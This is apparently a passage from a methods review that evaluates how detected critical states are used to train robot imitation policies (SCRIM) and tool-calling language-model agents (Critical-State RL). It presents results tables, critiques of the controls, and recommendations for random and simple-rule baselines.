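A robot that learns from demonstrations usually treats every recorded step as equally important. Ciftci and colleagues give critical steps more weight, using a measure called SCRIM that scores how much a small change to the expert's action can raise the estimated risk of failure. They convert these scores into weights and train a new policy to copy the demonstrations, penalizing errors more at steps with higher weights.

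They compared SCRIM weights with equal weights and with weights from four other scores. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the scores so that their weights were equally concentrated, as measured by the effective sample size, 1/Σp², where p is each step's share of the total weight. The table shows the success rate over 100 attempts.

| Weighting | StackCube | TurnFaucet | PegInsertion | Hammer | Average |
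|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| Closeness to the object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Small movements | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 |
| Variance of Q-values | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Best minus average Q-value | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |

The average gain over equal weights is 13 points, about four times its standard error, which accounts only for chance variation in the test attempts. Almost all of the gain comes from StackCube and Hammer. The comparison has to include equal weighting because beating a simple rule such as closeness to the object, which nearly destroys the policy, would mean very little.

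Part of the gain may come from tuning. The researchers report results in StackCube and TurnFaucet for several weight concentrations and several limits on the size of the change, and the published settings have the highest success rate in both tasks. Averaged over the other settings, SCRIM succeeds about 81% of the time in StackCube and 42% in TurnFaucet. A more typical gain is therefore 13 percentage points in StackCube, rather than 23, and 3 in TurnFaucet, rather than 8.

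Performance on PegInsertion did not improve. Ciftci and colleagues plausibly suggest that extra weight helps when the policy copies the expert less accurately at critical steps than elsewhere, which was true in StackCube but not in PegInsertion. The PegInsertion policy still fails about three times in four, but weighting the critical steps in these demonstrations more heavily apparently does not reduce those failures.

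A second experiment had a true random control. The researchers kept only a quarter of the recorded steps, chosen at random or with a preference for high SCRIM scores, and trained policies on them with equal weights. The average success rate was 47.0% with random steps and 54.0% with SCRIM. This seven-point difference is better evidence than the weighting result that flagged states are useful for training, because both policies had the same amount of data and the same training.

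On a real robot arm, SCRIM weighting raised the success rate from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging a roll of tape. With a quarter of the data, SCRIM selection had success rates of 68% and 60% on the two tasks, compared with 52% and 48% for random selection. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so the differences between SCRIM and random selection are four and three successes.

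SCRIM also needs between 100,000 and 1 million simulated steps to learn its scores. Any method might improve with that much extra practice, so Ciftci and colleagues gave the same number of steps to a rival method, which learns to correct the original policy directly. The rival did worse than SCRIM in three tasks and better in Hammer, by 79% to 74%.

### Choosing which turn to train in Critical-State RL

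*Critical-State RL* makes room for improvement part of the definition of a critical state. The method gives a model's response a local score, z, such as whether it made the required tool call. Q(x, a) is the average of z when the model takes action a in context x. Three conditions must hold:

- The local score captures everything about the action that affects the final result.
- The best action has a clearly higher average score than a reference policy achieves.
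- The average score varies between the actions that the current policy would take.

To check the last condition, the method estimates Var[Q(x, a)], the measure that Karino and colleagues derived, but replaces the return with z and draws actions from the current policy. It samples eight actions in the same context and continues from each one four times. With so few continuations, the averages differ by chance. Even if every action led to success half the time, the averages would have a variance of 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625, so the method subtracts an estimate of this noise. CARL instead removes later randomness by letting the agent continue deterministically.

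The main experiment trains Gemma 4 26B, an open model, on two kinds of task from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark. In one kind, the user's request requires a tool that the model doesn't receive until the next turn. In the other, the user leaves out a necessary detail until the next turn. In both, the researchers can train the model on its response before or after the missing tool or detail arrives.

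| Missing item | Response trained | Variance due to the action | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0 → 28.3 |
| Tool | Before | 0.0103 | 14.0 → 9.5 |
| Detail | Before (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5 → 47.3 |
| Detail | After | 0.0000 | 43.5 → 44.5 |

The control applies the same training to the other response. This comparison also tests two simple rules, "always train the earlier response" and "always train the later one". Each rule picks the better response in only one kind of task. The difference between training on the selected response and training on the alternative is large when the tool is missing. When a detail is missing, it is 2.8 points, or five or six of the 200 test items. Each selected response has four training runs, while each alternative has only one.

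Two correct choices out of two are also weak support for the selection method, since random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The researchers had already seen part of the pattern when they devised the variance measure, because they had run a pilot in which they trained the earlier response. Accuracy in the pilot rose from 11.0% to 13.5% with a missing tool and from 44.6% to 48.5% with a missing detail. When the tool was missing, the model already avoided premature changes about 97% of the time, which left little to learn at that turn.

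Further controls show that the training method matters as well as the choice of state. When the researchers used the result of the whole conversation as the reward, accuracy on the missing-detail tasks hardly changed, whether they trained the earlier response, the later one, a random selection of turns or all of them. On the missing-tool tasks, training the model to copy fixed answers at the selected turn made it six points worse. A failed attempt to improve an agent may therefore be due to the training method rather than the detector.

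### The control every test needs

To measure what flagged states contribute, researchers should run the same procedure on states chosen at random and on states chosen by a rule that takes little compute. Everything else should stay the same, including the exploration bonus, the number of settings they try and the total amount of simulation. If the detector uses a million simulation steps, each control should get a million extra steps of training.

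The random states should also match the flagged ones in timing. Suppose a detector flags states near the end of a 1,000-step episode. Restarts from there finish quickly, so the agent completes many more of them than it would from states spread evenly over the episode. The extra results might help it learn faster, even if the flagged states were poor choices within that final stretch. Drawing each random state from the same part of an episode as a flagged one removes this advantage.

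The choice of simple rule depends on the task. In Pong, the rule could be to restart the game whenever the ball turns toward the agent. For a language-model agent, it could be to train on every response that follows an error message. If the detector's states improve the agent no more than the states picked by the simple rule, the detector isn't worth using for training, even if it has found the right states.
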